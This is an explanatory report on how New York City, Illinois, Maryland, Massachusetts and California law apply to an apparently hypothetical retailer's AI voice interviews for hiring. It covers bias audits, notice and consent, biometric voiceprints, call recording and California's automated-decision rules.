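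Missing notices are separate violations and could cost more. If the city counted each uninformed applicant as a first violation, a thousand of them would cost the retailer $375,000. But the law does not make clear whether to count violations by applicant, job posting or tool, as Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance*, a study of how employers responded to the law in its first months.

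The applicant can't sue over a missing audit or notice, but she can complain to the department and sue for discrimination under other laws. An audit with a ratio of 0.46 would be useful evidence for a plaintiff, and the law requires the employer to post it on its own website, which gives the employer an incentive not to comply. Wright and colleagues suggest that some lawyers may advise clients that breaking the audit law is less risky than publishing such a figure. They cite a companion study in which several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

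### How many employers comply

To see what a job seeker could find, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking for an audit report and a notice about automated tools. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

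These low numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer for which the students found no audit or notice may not use an AEDT, or may have decided that its tool doesn't count as one. It may also have hidden its audit well, or sent its notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply. Nobody outside the company can tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned toward professional jobs and provides little evidence about large retailers hiring shop staff.

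Wright and colleagues found favorable results in the published audits, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues examined a larger set and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. The two results conflict less than they appear to because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits, each of which contains many ratios. Both sets include only audits that somebody chose to publish, which probably makes the tools look better than they are.

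The definition of an AEDT is one likely reason for the silence. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), the journalist Hilke Schellmann said that many employers use human involvement as a loophole. The loophole is legally narrower than some of them seem to think. Wright and colleagues found employers telling applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but the law still applies if the score counts most. However, the weight given to a score is internal to each employer, so whether the same software is treated as needing an audit can depend on what the employer admits.

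### The State Comptroller's audit

The city has done little to check these claims. According to DLA Piper, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review in December 2025 that called the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective".

The department had reviewed the audits published by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published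 an audit, so the review found problems among employers that had made some effort and could not measure how many others should have published an audit but did not.

The department mostly waited for complaints and received hardly any. In September 2024, more than a year after enforcement began, a spokesperson told Columbia News Service that the city had received none. The Comptroller's staff found one reason when they made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about an AEDT. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer instead.

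Even with better call routing, many applicants couldn't give the department what it asks for in a complaint, which is the name of the tool and an explanation of the suspected violation. A person whose résumé was rejected by software usually doesn't know that software was used. The applicant in New York does know that she talked to an AI interviewer, but the page had the retailer's branding, so she may not know that AWS made it. She also can't see how much her score counted, so she doesn't know whether the retailer needed an audit.

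Sources disagree about whether the department has to wait for a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement. The law's text supports the Comptroller at least in part, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations and doesn't mention a complaint as a condition. It doesn't specify which records an employer must hand over.

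The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. Demonstrations could help with an employer like the retailer, because a recruiter demonstrating the dashboard has to show which applicants she looks at.

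But the department declined to research why complaints are so rare or to set up a process to find violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it may look at some. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement after the audit. That may happen, but the department refused the changes that would matter most for employers that publish nothing, since they can break the law without giving anyone a reason to complain.

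Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a rule against hidden hotel fees, a lawsuit and a settlement over delivery workers' pay, and cases against employment agencies that charged job seekers illegally. One of those agencies faces more than $2.2 million in penalties. The firm's April account includes no case about automated hiring tools. An August survey of workplace AI rules by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the Comptroller's audit as the main development under Local Law 144.

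The rule seems likely to stay the same for a while. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027*, which lists the rules the department plans to write or amend between July 2026 and June 2027, includes none on AEDTs. An employer that starts using Connect Talent this winter can therefore expect the same three ways of meeting the definition, and the same comparison at the median, when its first audit is due for renewal.

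## Illinois and Maryland: notice, consent and recorded voices

Three Illinois statutes could apply to an interview for the retailer's Chicago store: one on video interviews, one on AI and discrimination, and one on biometric data. The main duties depend on whether the employer uses AI in hiring and what it collects from applicants. An employer can avoid New York City's audit law by giving the interview score no more weight than any other factor, but that would barely help in Illinois.

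### Whether a voice interview is a video interview

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act (*Public Act 101-0260*) took effect in January 2020 and covers jobs based in Illinois. Before an employer asks for a video interview, it must tell the applicant that AI may analyze the video. It must also explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and get the applicant's consent. The employer may not use AI to evaluate anyone who has not consented.

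The employer may share the video only with people whose expertise or technology is necessary to evaluate the applicant. If the applicant asks, the employer has 30 days to delete the interview and tell everyone who received a copy to delete it too, including backups. The 2019 text sets no fine and gives applicants no express right to sue.

The act probably doesn't apply to a Connect Talent interview. It covers employers that ask applicants "to record video interviews" and use AI to analyze "applicant-submitted videos". It doesn't define "video", but AWS describes a voice interview with no picture. Applicants also talk to software that records them, instead of recording themselves and sending in the result, so the act's coverage would be debatable even if their cameras were on. An applicant's lawyer could argue that a scored voice recording raises the same concerns as a scored video, but a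 court would have to ignore the word "video" throughout the act to agree.

A cautious retailer might follow the video act anyway. Giving notice and getting consent would be easy, but the other duties are harder. AWS needs the interview to score it but not to improve its products, so the retailer would have to opt out of that second use. Deletion could also conflict with record-keeping rules. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026) reproduces the existing rule, which requires employers to keep interview forms, tests and other documents on each applicant for a year. If those documents include recordings and the video act doesn't apply, a retailer that deletes an interview on request could be breaking the rule.

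An Illinois amendment that took effect in 2022 makes one duty depend on human involvement. An employer that relies solely on AI analysis of a video interview to decide whom to meet in person must report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state every year. If the Chicago interviews were on video and the recruiter met the shortlisted applicants, the retailer would probably have to report, because it rejects the other 800 applicants on their scores alone.

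### AI notices and discriminatory effects

The second statute clearly covers voice interviews. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, usually called HB 3773, amended the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's general discrimination law, effective January 1, 2026. Its definition of AI includes any system that infers from its input how to produce recommendations or decisions. It applies to employers with as few as one employee in Illinois for 20 weeks of the year.

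Under HB 3773, an employer commits a civil rights violation if it fails to notify an employee that it uses AI in recruitment, hiring or various other employment decisions. The law has no exception for employers whose recruiters make the final choice.

The text is less clear on whether the duty extends to job applicants. The act's definition of "employee" includes people who work for pay and applicants for apprenticeships, but it doesn't mention ordinary job applicants. The act's pregnancy rules refer to a "job applicant or employee", which suggests the legislature named applicants separately when it meant to cover them. But a notice about AI in recruitment would be of little use if only existing employees received it. The department included "prospective employees" in its proposed rules, and the law firm Seyfarth also reads the statute as covering applicants, so the retailer would be unwise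 to assume they are excluded.

The legislature left the timing and form of the notice to the department, which published proposed rules on May 15, 2026. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that the department postponed the rulemaking on June 2 and canceled a public hearing. The department said it needed to work with other state agencies and gave no new date. It does not appear to have published a new version. The duty to give notice still applies, but no rule specifies what an adequate notice contains.

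The withdrawn draft is the best available guide. It would require notice whenever AI output "influences or facilitates" a hiring decision, and its examples include analyzing word choice or voice in online interviews and transcripts. An employer that avoided New York's audit by giving the interview a third of the weight would still have to give notice in Chicago.

The notice would have to appear in the job posting and on the employer's website, among other places. The Illinois Department of Human Rights wanted it to include:

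- the AI system's developer, product name and vendor
- the decision it influences and the types of jobs it is used for
- its purpose and the categories of personal data it collects
- a contact for questions
- the right to request a reasonable accommodation, and how to do so

An applicant who saw only the retailer's branding would therefore learn that AWS made the interviewer. The employer would have to keep its notices and records of its AI use for three years. The draft would not require consent or give applicants a way to opt out.

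It would also treat a third party as an employer if it acts for the employer and exercises control over its hiring. Seyfarth thinks this could include some technology vendors. AWS could reply that the retailer approves the questions and sets the cut-off, though AWS's software scores the answers.

HB 3773 also prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, so women at the Chicago store could use their impact ratio of 0.67 as evidence. Illinois doesn't require the retailer to calculate that ratio, so the retailer or a complainant would have to find any discrimination themselves. New York City's audit law requires the calculation but doesn't prohibit any result.

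Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. In a city as segregated as Chicago, preferring applicants from certain neighborhoods can amount to preferring a race. The retailer could violate this rule if it asked how an applicant would get to a six o'clock shift and the software scored applicants lower for long commutes. The applicant might name a neighborhood without giving a zip code, and it's unclear from the law's text whether the rule covers that. The prohibition on discriminatory effects could apply whether or not it does.

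Another law, the Civil Rights Safeguard Act, codifies disparate impact in the Human Rights Act for employment generally. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026). Christlieb, Topic and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Laws Codifying Disparate Impact and Requiring Jury Duty Pay*, attribute the law partly to the federal government's retreat from disparate-impact claims. They advise employers to be ready to show that a practice with an adverse impact is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that no less discriminatory alternative serves the same purpose. HB 3773's section on AI contains no such defense, so it is uncertain whether an employer could raise one against a claim under that section. An employer that tried would need a validation study.

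### When a recording becomes a voiceprint

The costliest of the three statutes may not apply. Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA) covers identifiers including fingerprints, face scans and voiceprints, but doesn't define a voiceprint. In ordinary technical use, a voiceprint is a set of numbers that software computes from features of a voice, such as its pitch and resonance, and that differs from one speaker to the next. Software can compare two voiceprints to judge whether the same person is speaking. A recording stores the sound of a conversation, and a transcript stores the words. Saving a recording doesn't create a voiceprint, though anyone with the right software can make one from it.

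Before a company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long. It must also get a written release, which can be an electronic signature. The company needs a public policy for destroying the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It may not disclose a voiceprint without consent, with a few exceptions such as a court warrant. It may not sell or "otherwise profit from" a voiceprint, and the act makes no exception for consent. If AWS's stored interviews included voiceprints, using them to improve its products might therefore be illegal even with a signed release.

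People can sue under BIPA themselves and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher, plus legal fees. Since an amendment in August 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same voiceprint from the same person by the same method owes that person only one recovery. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), the federal appeals court for the region applied this limit to cases already pending. Even so, a thousand Chicago applicants could claim $1 million for negligent collection, or $5 million if the retailer had been reckless. Improper disclosure is a separate violation with its own recovery.

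Whether the retailer faces this risk depends on how Connect Talent works and who holds the data. If the software transcribes speech and scores only the text, it doesn't need a voiceprint. If it checks that the person in the interview is the same one who took the skills assessment, it may well need one. Systems that analyze tone or hesitation fall in between, because they measure the voice but perhaps not in enough detail to identify anyone. BIPA applies to any private company that collects the data, so AWS could be a defendant too.

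AWS has not published these facts. Its *Getting the Most Out of Amazon Connect* says that a separate product, Voice ID, analyzes speech to create a "digital voiceprint", but nothing indicates that Connect Talent uses Voice ID. Other vendors are more specific. Greenhouse's *Voice AI Data Processing FAQ* says that its interviewer scores the transcript and does no voiceprinting. Talkpush's *Video and Voice ID Print* describes a recruiting product that compares candidates' voices with a stored voiceprint to catch impostors, and flags recordings that contain another voice. The retailer should get a written answer from AWS on which of these products Connect Talent resembles.

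A vendor's assurance that it never identifies anyone may not be a sufficient defense. In *Delgado v. Meta*, an Illinois woman claims that Meta collects voiceprints without permission. A federal judge in California refused to end the case before trial, as Varona (2026) reported in *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, but the ruling did not establish that Meta broke the law. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* warns employers that voice data capable of identifying people creates a risk of litigation even if the company never uses it that way. If other courts take the same approach, a vendor would have to show what its data could reveal, which is harder than showing what it does with the data.

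Transcription services have already attracted lawsuits. In December 2025, a plaintiff named Cruz sued Fireflies.AI, which makes software that joins online meetings and takes notes. She alleges that its "speaker recognition" feature creates voiceprints even of participants who don't use the service, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois BIPA Suit Targets AI Note‑Takers* (2026). According to Fisher Phillips' *AI Meeting Tools Are the Latest Target of Illinois BIPA Class Actions*, she also claims that the company never told her in writing that it was collecting biometric data and never gave her a chance to consent. Top Class Actions (2026) reported a second suit against the company in March, by Ethan Fricker. These allegations are unproven, and they apply only partly to an AI interviewer, because a note-taker has to tell several people apart to attribute their words, but only one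 person speaks in a Connect Talent interview.

Job applicants have also sued an AI interview company under BIPA, though over faces rather than voices. In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, they alleged that HireVue had collected their facial geometry during video interviews, and in 2024 a federal court in Chicago allowed claims to proceed.

### Maryland's waiver for facial recognition

Since October 2020, Maryland has barred employers from using a facial recognition service to create a facial template during a job interview unless the applicant signs a waiver. A facial template is a pattern that software extracts from an image of a face, the counterpart of a voiceprint. The waiver must be in plain language and include the applicant's name, the interview date, the applicant's consent to facial recognition and whether the applicant has read the waiver.

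If the retailer opened a store in Baltimore and used Connect Talent to hire for it, this law would probably not apply, since the software can't make a facial template from sound. The law wouldn't cover a video interview either if the software scored only the words. Maryland's law on recording conversations would still apply to both kinds of interview, audio and video.

### Recording the conversation

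Federal law and most states, including New York and Colorado, allow one party to a conversation to record it without telling the others. About a dozen states, including California, Illinois and Maryland, require everyone's consent. But the Illinois law prohibits only secret recordings of private conversations, so an employer that openly announces the recording faces much less legal risk there.

The retailer is a party to the interview, so it can record without the applicant's consent in New York, but it needs consent in Los Angeles. A Californian can claim $5,000 for each violation, so a thousand applicants recorded without consent could claim $5 million. When an applicant and a store are in different states, it is safest to follow the stricter law. Showing every American applicant the same consent screen is simpler than working out where each one is.

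It is harder to determine whether AWS is also listening. A company that records its own calls with a vendor's software can argue that the software is just a tool, like a tape recorder. That argument is weaker if the vendor can use the recordings for its own purposes, because the vendor then looks more like a third party to the call. Some courts applying California's law ask only whether the vendor can use the recordings this way, while others ask whether it actually does.

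Holland & Knight (2026) describes a case about Invoca, whose software analyzes business calls. The court adopted the "mere capability" approach and allowed an eavesdropping claim over undisclosed AI analysis of conversations, including sentiment detection. The plaintiff had alleged that Invoca was able to use the data for its own purposes and had done so.

AWS's default terms let it use interviews to improve its products, which weakens the retailer's position under either test. Opting out should help under the test of actual use, but it might not be enough under the capability test. AWS would still process the recordings, and the plaintiff could argue that only a setting prevents AWS from using them that way.

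AWS could also argue that AI interviews differ from the call-center cases because it can't eavesdrop on a conversation with its own software. Invoca's software analyzed calls between a business and its customers, but in a Connect Talent interview the applicant speaks only with the software. The applicant could answer that the page carried the retailer's name and that he thought he was talking only to the retailer. A notice that names AWS would largely avoid this dispute.

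Federal law gives applicants less help. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a wiretapping claim against the call platform RingCentral and its customer Heartland Dental. Holland & Knight notes that the plaintiff sued only under federal wiretapping law, so the ruling did not decide whether a state claim might succeed.

### CVS and the Massachusetts lie-detector law

Consent isn't always enough. In Massachusetts, an employer may not require or even request that an applicant take a lie-detector test, and job applications must carry a notice of this ban. The statute covers polygraphs and any other device or written examination whose results are used to help detect deception or assess a person's honesty.

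Brendan Baker sued the pharmacy chain CVS in 2023 after taking a Hirevue video interview for a job there. He alleged that the interview included questions about integrity, and that software analyzed his expressions and voice to help judge traits such as honesty. He also said that CVS had not given him the required notice. In February 2024, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The parties settled later that year, so no court decided whether an AI interview can count as a lie detector.

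The retailer could create a similar problem without changing the software. A recruiter worried about theft might add "integrity" to the competencies in the interview plan, and the retailer would then be using a machine to score the honesty of applicants in Boston. Scoring only the transcript would make the interview less like a polygraph, but that might not be enough, because the law refers to written examinations. An employer hiring in Massachusetts would do better to ask how an applicant handled a cash discrepancy and score the procedure the applicant followed.

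### What the Chicago applicant can refuse

If a man applies for a stockroom job at the Chicago store this month, the retailer should tell him that it uses AI in hiring. The job posting is the safest place to do this because the department chose it in its withdrawn draft. The retailer doesn't need his consent for this use of AI. Before the interview starts, it should also tell him that the software records the conversation and that AWS processes it, and ask him to accept. If the software makes a voiceprint, the retailer must first give him the written details and have him sign a release. The video act's explanation and consent requirements probably don't apply to an interview without video.

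If the applicant refuses to be recorded, the retailer can't secretly record him, and if he refuses to sign a release, it can't take his voiceprint. But none of these Illinois laws gives him a general right to an interview with a person. The video act bars employers from using AI to evaluate applicants who have not consented, but it doesn't require employers to evaluate them another way. The retailer could offer him a phone call with a recruiter, or it could close his application.

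His position is stronger if he needs a different format because of a disability. The retailer may then have to provide one as a reasonable accommodation. Under the Human Rights Act, an applicant with a condition related to pregnancy can also ask for changes to the application process, such as breaks or a different time, and the employer must make them unless it can prove undue hardship. An applicant who just doesn't want software to judge him has no comparable claim, and may have to accept the interview or look for work elsewhere.

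## California: discrimination rules and privacy rules for the same interview

Two California agencies regulate the interviews for the retailer's Los Angeles store. The Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, in force since October 1, 2025, apply whether the software makes the decision alone or helps a person make it. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply only if no person takes a real part in the decision, and their main duties begin on January 1, 2027. Having a recruiter read every transcript can therefore exempt the retailer from most of the privacy rules, but the discrimination rules still apply. Either way, the retailer needs each applicant's consent to record the interview.

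### Software that helps a person decide

The council's regulations interpret the Fair Employment and Housing Act, the state's main workplace discrimination law. When the council adopted them, its members emphasized that they were adapting the act to new software, not making new law, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025).

The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines an automated-decision system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about a job or another employment benefit. Its examples include software that analyzes word choice or voice in online interviews, so Connect Talent qualifies. It would still qualify if the retailer gave the interview score only a third of the weight,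 although the retailer would then not need an audit in New York. The act applies to employers with five or more employees, counting those outside California.

An employer may not use an automated-decision system that discriminates against a protected group. If the interview has an adverse impact on a group, the employer has to show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. California's Civil Rights Council defines adverse impact using the 1978 federal guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule. An impact ratio of 0.67 for women in Los Angeles is below four-fifths, so the retailer would need a validation study to defend the interview. Applicants aged 40 or older get similar protection in California, although New York's audits don't cover age.

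### Bias tests as evidence

The council does not require employers to test for bias. But if an applicant sues, evidence of testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to the case. The regulations list what is relevant about the testing: its quality, effectiveness, recency and scope, its results, and what the employer did about them.

The retailer could defend itself in Los Angeles with the audit it commissioned for New York. The audit would carry some weight, but the applicant could challenge its scope if it compared groups only at the median or pooled results from other employers. She could also challenge its recency if AWS had replaced the scoring model since the audit. If the audit had found a ratio of 0.67 and the retailer had kept the same cut-off, its position would be worse, because she could use both the result and the lack of a response against it.

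Unlike employers in New York, California employers can keep the results of their bias tests private until someone sues. Failing to test can count against them, but some lawyers may still advise against testing because a bad result that the client ignores could do more damage in court than no result.

### Four years of records

The regulations extend the time employers must keep hiring records from two years to four and add automated-decision system data to those records. This data includes anything that goes into or comes out of the system and any data used to customize it for the employer. For the retailer, that probably means the recordings, transcripts, scores, reasons and interview plan. Employers must also keep selection criteria, so the retailer should keep a record of its cut-off. If someone files a complaint, the retailer must keep the relevant data on every candidate for the same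 position at that store, including the 800 applicants whose briefs nobody opened, until the case is over.

California employers must also keep data on each applicant's race, sex and national origin, which they collect on a form separate from the application. Applicants may leave the form blank. The retailer will therefore have most of what it needs to calculate impact ratios in Los Angeles, whereas in New York it could avoid asking applicants for this data.

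California's privacy law gives an applicant the right to have her data deleted, but a business can refuse if another law, such as the four-year rule, requires it to keep the data. The retailer could therefore keep her interview. That exception would not obviously cover an extra copy that AWS stores to improve its own products.

### Tone, pauses and accents

The council warns that software may discriminate by race, national origin, gender or disability if it analyzes an applicant's tone of voice, and against people with certain disabilities if it measures reaction time. The council does not ban either measurement, but the employer may have to offer a reasonable accommodation. The employer also may not use a test that screens out disabled people unless the test is job-related, necessary for the business and no more discriminatory than an equally effective alternative.

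An applicant who stammers could do badly even if Connect Talent scored only the transcript, because repeated and broken-off words can make a good answer look disorganized. The regulations require a test to measure the intended skill, not the disability, unless the disability affects that skill. The retailer would struggle to defend a low score for a stockroom job. For a sales job, it could argue that the job is talking to customers, but a longer interview or one with a person might show the applicant's ability just as well.

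She would not need statistics to prove that the interview screened her out. This matters because nobody is required to calculate an impact ratio for people who stammer, and a thousand applicants might include only a handful of them.

California prohibits discrimination based on accent unless the employer proves that the accent materially interferes with the person's ability to do the job. The rule also applies when the discrimination comes from software. An immigrant from Lagos could rely on it in Los Angeles, but a New York audit would count him with all other Black applicants.

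The software's follow-up questions create another risk. Before a job offer, employers may not ask questions likely to reveal a disability. They also may not use questions about availability to find out an applicant's religion or medical condition, and must make clear that applicants need not disclose legally protected reasons for a scheduling limit. The recruiter can check the planned questions against these rules, but not the ones the software generates during the interview. If an applicant says she can't work on Saturdays and the AI interviewer asks why, she may have to choose between revealing her religion and seeming evasive.

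### When the vendor is an agent

The regulations define an agent as anyone who acts for an employer, directly or indirectly, to perform a function that employers traditionally perform themselves, such as screening applicants. This includes screening that an automated system does in whole or in part. An agent also counts as an employer under the act, so an applicant could sue a vendor that was an agent.

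Connect Talent interviews and scores applicants, which are traditional employer functions. AWS could reply, as in Illinois, that it only supplies a tool and the retailer controls the hiring. The regulations do not specify whether a vendor whose software runs on its own servers is performing the employer's functions or only supplying a tool. Bloomberg Law reported that the council left it to the state legislature to decide how far AI developers are liable. A federal court has let applicants pursue an agency claim against the software company Workday.

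A vendor that is not an agent could still be liable for assisting an act it knows is unlawful discrimination. That would be hard to prove against AWS because it does not routinely learn the race or sex of a customer's applicants.

### When the privacy rules apply

The privacy rules implement the California Consumer Privacy Act, which also protects job applicants who live in the state. The act covers for-profit companies that do business in California and have annual revenue above roughly $26.6 million, as well as smaller ones that trade in personal data on a large scale. It covers a national retailer, but a family-owned shop with six employees probably has to follow only the council's regulations.

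The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define ADMT as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. "Substantially replace" means that the business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". For a person's involvement to count, the reviewer must:

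- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyze the output, and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

Earlier drafts of the rules were broader. In 2023, the agency was considering rules for software that helps people decide, and business groups wanted the right to opt out to cover only fully automated decisions. Consumer Watchdog (2023), an advocacy group, supported the broader version because it would stop companies from using a person's approval as a loophole. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) still covered technology that substantially facilitates human decisions. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the draft rules conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. The agency gave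 businesses much of what they had asked for by dropping the broader definition from the final rules. The three conditions limit the loophole but do not close it, since the agency sets no minimum review time and never requires the reviewer to disagree with the software.

### Two recruiters in Los Angeles

Suppose a recruiter in Los Angeles reads the transcripts of all thousand interviews and can overrule any score. She meets the first condition if she has learned what the scores mean, and the last if her authority to overrule them is real. That authority would be doubtful if her manager reversed every change she made.

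The condition about other relevant information can be hard to meet. If the retailer also considers shop experience, a recruiter who sees only AWS's dashboard has not reviewed everything relevant to the decision, because the dashboard omits résumés. She could look up the applications in the retailer's own database, but then she would see the names that AWS had hidden. An employer that hires on the interview alone avoids this problem because the transcript and recording contain most of the relevant information.

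If she meets all three conditions, the software is not ADMT for these decisions. The retailer then does not have to give applicants an ADMT notice, a chance to opt out or an explanation of the scoring, even if she agrees with the software every time. In New York, the retailer would still need an audit if the score counted more than any other factor, even if she read just as carefully.

The retailer's recruiter looks only at the 200 top-scoring applicants. She may be sufficiently involved in those 200 decisions, but nobody reviews the software's output for the other 800. The agency counts hiring as a significant decision, and that includes any decision to deny someone a job opportunity. The software therefore seems to be ADMT for those 800 applicants.

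A manager who sets a cut-off score in October has not analyzed the answers of someone who interviews in November, though the retailer could argue that a person made the decision by choosing the cut-off. The retailer could also have the recruiter scroll through the full list of scores and allow her to overturn any rejection. She would then have seen the output for all thousand applicants, but it is hard to call that an analysis of the output and the other relevant information.

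The retailer does not know which side of this line an applicant will fall on until after the interview, so it would have to give the notice to all 1,000 applicants. To avoid the rules altogether, it could have someone review the remaining 800 briefs, which would take about 67 hours at five minutes each.

The employment law firm Littler points out that even software that applies a simple rule, such as rejecting everyone without a certain certificate, may count as ADMT. If the retailer weighted the interview, experience and availability equally and let a spreadsheet reject everyone below a certain total, it could avoid New York's audit but still be subject to California's privacy rules.

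### What the retailer owes from January

The ADMT duties begin on January 1, less than four weeks from now, so they don't cover the retailer's current Christmas hiring unless it continues into the new year. From that date, the retailer must give each applicant a notice before or when it collects the information it plans to score. Unlike New York, California has no waiting period, so the notice can appear on screen just before the interview.

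The notice must describe the specific decision, the kinds of personal information that affect the score, and how the retailer uses the score. If a person takes part in the decision but does too little to meet the three conditions, the notice must explain that person's role. The retailer would presumably have to write that nobody looks at applicants who score below the cut-off. The notice may leave out trade secrets.

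People can generally opt out of ADMT, but hiring has an exception. According to Littler, an employer does not have to offer an opt-out if it uses the technology solely to assess an applicant's ability to perform at work, and if the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The retailer would struggle to show this with an impact ratio of 0.67 and no validation study, so if it breached the discrimination rules, it could also lose the exception.

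Employers that try to predict who will stay may also be unable to use the exception. The agency's definition of "performance at work" excludes a person's interest in looking for other jobs. AWS's Pasquale DeMaio has mentioned that an employer could adjust its threshold to improve retention, but an employer that did so would arguably be assessing something other than performance.

The retailer could instead let rejected applicants appeal. CompliancePoint's *CCPA ADMT, Cybersecurity Audit, and Risk Assessment Rules Finalized* describes an appeal to a qualified human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. This option may take the least staff time. If 50 of the 800 appealed, a reviewer spending half an hour on each would finish in 25 hours. But the retailer would be relying on most people not to appeal, and an applicant who does not know how close she came to the cut-off may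 not think it worth trying.

Applicants can also ask how the retailer used ADMT in their case, and the retailer has to explain the system's logic and the applicant's outcome in plain language. AWS supplies reasons for each competency score, which should help, but only the retailer can explain why it chose its cut-off.

### Risk assessments

Since January 1, 2026, businesses have had to complete a risk assessment before the interviews begin. The agency gave them until the end of 2027 to assess activities already under way on that date. Connect Talent was not yet available then, so the extension does not cover interviews conducted with it.

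In the assessment, the retailer weighs the benefits of the interviews against the risks to applicants' privacy, which include unlawful discrimination and the loss of economic opportunities. It must state a more specific purpose than "to improve our services" and describe the software's logic, including its assumptions and limitations, how long it will keep the data, and what safeguards it plans. Someone with authority to help decide whether the interviews go ahead must approve the assessment. If a change, such as a new scoring model, creates new harms or makes existing ones more likely, the retailer must update the assessment within 45 days.

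The retailer does not have to publish the assessment. By April 1, 2028, one of its executives must attest to the agency, under penalty of perjury, to the assessments the retailer conducted in 2026 and 2027. The agency or the state's attorney general can demand the full report at any time, and the retailer must provide it within 30 days.

If a business trains ADMT on personal information and makes it available to others for significant decisions, it must also give them all the facts it has that they need for their own assessments. The retailer could use this rule to ask AWS for the test results that the contract does not promise. But AWS could answer that it does not supply ADMT, because its terms require employers to review every result. The retailer's breach of those terms might then weaken its claim to the information.

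An employer that reads every transcript may still have to carry out an assessment. The National Law Review notes that the rules add obligations for extensive profiling through systematic observation, which the agency defines to include audio recording. Recording interviews and scoring people's abilities arguably fits that description, whoever makes the decision.

Applicants can complain to the agency about a missing notice or assessment, but they cannot sue over it. They can sue for discrimination under the Fair Employment and Housing Act.

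### From SB 7 to SB 947

California's unions wanted the legislature to go further. In 2025, it passed state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. It would also have required them to notify employees and job applicants in writing about the use of AI in employment decisions, according to the law firm Ogletree.

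Supporters argued that software for managing workers increases the risk of errors and bias and leaves nobody accountable. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labor federation, said that "bosses should have souls". BenefitsPRO (2025) reported that McNerney put the number of worker-management products at more than 550 and warned that some had led employers to fire people by mistake.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025. He shared the concern about misuse but called the restrictions overly broad. Fisher Phillips (2025), a law firm that represents employers, highlighted his objection to "unfocused notification requirements" that would have applied even to simple scheduling software. The objection is fair for notices that employees would see so often that they stopped reading them, but it is weaker for a notice about an interview that decides whether someone gets a job.

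Newsom also believed the forthcoming privacy rules already partly covered some of these uses, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025). That coverage has a large gap for job applicants, because an employer does not have to give the ADMT notice if its recruiter meets the three conditions.

McNerney returned in February 2026 with SB 947, a narrower bill that the labor federation again backed. It passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, and Newsom signed it on September 30. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), which takes effect on July 1, 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other information, such as a manager's evaluation or the employee's work. If that person cannot confirm the software's output,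 the employer may not use it for the decision. The privacy rules have no such requirement, so a reviewer can accept a score under them without finding anything to support it.

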